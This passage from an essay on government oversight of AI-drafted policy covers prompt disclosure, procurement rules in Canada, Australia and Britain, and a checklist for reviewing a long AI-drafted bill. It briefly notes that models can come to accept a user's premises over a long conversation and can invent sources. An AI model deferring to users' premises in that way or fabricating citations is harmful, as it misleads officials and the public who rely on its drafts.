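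A yes-or-no declaration of AI use warns reviewers that nobody may have read the sources, but it soon becomes useless if the answer is yes for every paper. The prompts are much more informative. Ascher wants reviewers to see them, because they can show an official leading the model towards an answer. "Write the case for licensing" and "compare licensing with the alternatives" can produce equally polished papers, but only the second prompt asks for a comparison. Reviewers would need the whole exchange, because models can come to treat a user's premises as established over a long conversation. Even then, an official could work out the answer in one conversation and submit the record of another.

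Independent bodies, such as legislative research services and audit offices, can catch mistaken assumptions that everyone in a department shares. Their staff don't answer to the minister, so they lose little by saying a cost estimate is wrong. But audit offices usually look at a policy after it has taken effect, and research services are often too small to study every bill.

### Patrols and complaints

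In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways in which Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrols", it examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine decisions and complain, and steps in when they do. They argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols take time on work that nobody objects to.

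A department can have staff check random samples of a draft, or publish it for comment so that outsiders can report errors. Outside review seems to have the better record with AI drafts, since outsiders found the invented sources in all the known cases. But a department that catches an invented source before publication has no reason to announce it, so the comparison is unfair to internal checks.

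Outside groups can also raise alarms about rules that nobody has yet shown to be faulty. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, urges advocacy groups to search the Transportation Department's new rules for bad reasoning and to press the department to disclose its use of AI. He thinks a court might hold that an agency can't meet its legal duties by proofreading a model's output, but he calls the arguments for this untested.

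Outsiders can't complain about a confidential cabinet paper, so departments need routine checks for those. Outsiders can complain about public papers, but if they do so only after the sign-off, the damage may take a year to repair, as it has with South Africa's AI policy. Departments can therefore publish the draft, its sources and the prompts before anybody signs. Machine-written complaints will make the genuine ones harder to find, but a complaint that names a page and a missing source takes only minutes to check.

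### Rules now in force

Most of the new rules concern suppliers. Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after a news outlet reported false citations in a health workforce plan from Deloitte. New bidding forms followed on 15 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI. The province can refuse or modify any of these uses, order a supplier to disable an AI feature, and audit what the supplier has done.

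The Canadian Press obtained Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 agreement with Deloitte, which did not mention AI (*Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*, 2026). The agency also asked the other provinces about their rules. Alberta expects companies to be able to explain their use of AI and to keep records for an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions.

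Newfoundland's rules would not have caught the errors in its other faulty report, a ten-year plan for education. The Independent reports that the plan's writers thought the errors had probably been introduced inside government, after they submitted their draft. A supplier's declaration does not cover changes that officials make later. The province has begun a separate review of its own use of AI.

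Australia has gone furthest in regulating consultants' use of AI. The government published model contract clauses on AI in March 2025, according to *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's own lawyers. Agencies don't have to use them (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, *New model clauses for AI*, 2025). After Deloitte's faulty report, the government decided that firms on its main consultancy panels must say when they bid whether they plan to use AI. It also planned a clause that keeps contractors fully responsible for their work, whether or not AI helped to produce it (Oberon Review, *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*).

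Australia's Department of Finance then changed the panels' templates so that an agency either consents to AI use or refuses it. If it consents, the supplier may use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. Those records could help an auditor reconstruct how a faulty report was produced. But the supplier still does the checking, and Deloitte presumably had quality checks in 2025 too.

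British guidance is less strict. *PPN 017* (2025) offers departments sample questions for bidders about whether they used AI to write their tender or will use it in the service. In one, bidders confirm, yes or no, that they have checked the text for accuracy. Departments don't have to use these questions and should not consider the answers when scoring bids.

Rules for officials are newer and looser. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs has promised AI checks and declarations. In Australia, staff guidance from the Department of Finance requires disclosure when AI content "significantly influences decision-making", when readers could reasonably mistake it for human work, or when no subject expert has reviewed it. The guidance doesn't require disclosure when staff use AI for routine drafting or summarising and a staff member approves the result. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping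 Rules* dates the two released versions of the guidance to March and April 2026.

Some work falls under both halves of that guidance. A two-page digest of objections, for example, is a routine summary that can also significantly influence a minister. Officials decide for themselves which half applies, so the South African officials who used ChatGPT to edit the AI policy could have told themselves that this was routine drafting.

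Compliance is mostly unmeasured. The closest test is the information regulator's review of 23 Australian agencies, which covered automated decisions, not drafting. According to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, all 23 published the information page that the law requires, but 43 per cent did not mention automated decisions on it.

Individual departments report on themselves. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, an AI-written summary, describes the department's table of its own compliance with the government's AI policy. As of early 2026, most items were "in development", with due dates running to December. The department has also promised that a human will check all AI output before anyone acts on it. Nobody appears to have tested whether that happens. The British and Swedish parliamentary texts that looked machine-written suggest that voluntary disclosure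 is rare.

### Two hours with a 600-page bill

Suppose a minister has two hours to decide whether to send a 600-page AI-drafted bill to parliament. Reading all of it would take 20 hours at the speed assumed earlier. In two hours the minister could read 60 pages and do nothing else, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand.

The minister approved the aims and options months ago. The bill has 12 parts, each with a named owner. In the week before the meeting, officials run the automatic citation check, verify every limit, penalty, deadline and sum, and check 130 other claims chosen at random. A separate team writes down its five strongest objections to the bill, with page numbers. Once the checks begin, nobody may change the text without telling the minister.

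The two hours could then go like this:

1. **Unexplained clauses (15 minutes).** The minister reads the list of clauses that match no approved decision, along with the results of the checks.
2. **The strongest powers (40 minutes).** The minister personally reads about 20 pages, covering new offences, powers for ministers, and clauses that override other laws.
3. **Objections (25 minutes).** The opposing team presents its case and the drafters answer it.
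4. **Owners (25 minutes).** The minister picks three of the 12 owners at random and asks each to explain one page without notes, including what alternatives they rejected. If four owners don't understand their parts, there is about a three in four chance of picking at least one of them.
5. **Decision (15 minutes).** The minister signs, sends the bill back, or removes the parts that nobody could explain.

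The last step works only if the minister is free to send the bill back, so the timetable needs a few spare weeks. The minister should also decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as one invented source or one owner who can't explain a page, because it is too easy to excuse a fault the night before the announcement.

Several kinds of failure would still get through:

- A single false claim outside the figures that officials checked in full has a 74 per cent chance of escaping the sample.
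- Two clauses may be harmless separately and harmful together. A definition on page 40 could widen an offence on page 480, and their owners might never compare notes.
- An owner may have learned the model's explanation by heart. Twenty-five minutes of questions will expose ignorance more reliably than borrowed understanding.
- The drafting model and the opposing team's model may share a blind spot, in which case the five objections will miss it too.
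- If nobody thought of an option at the start, no later step is likely to bring it up.
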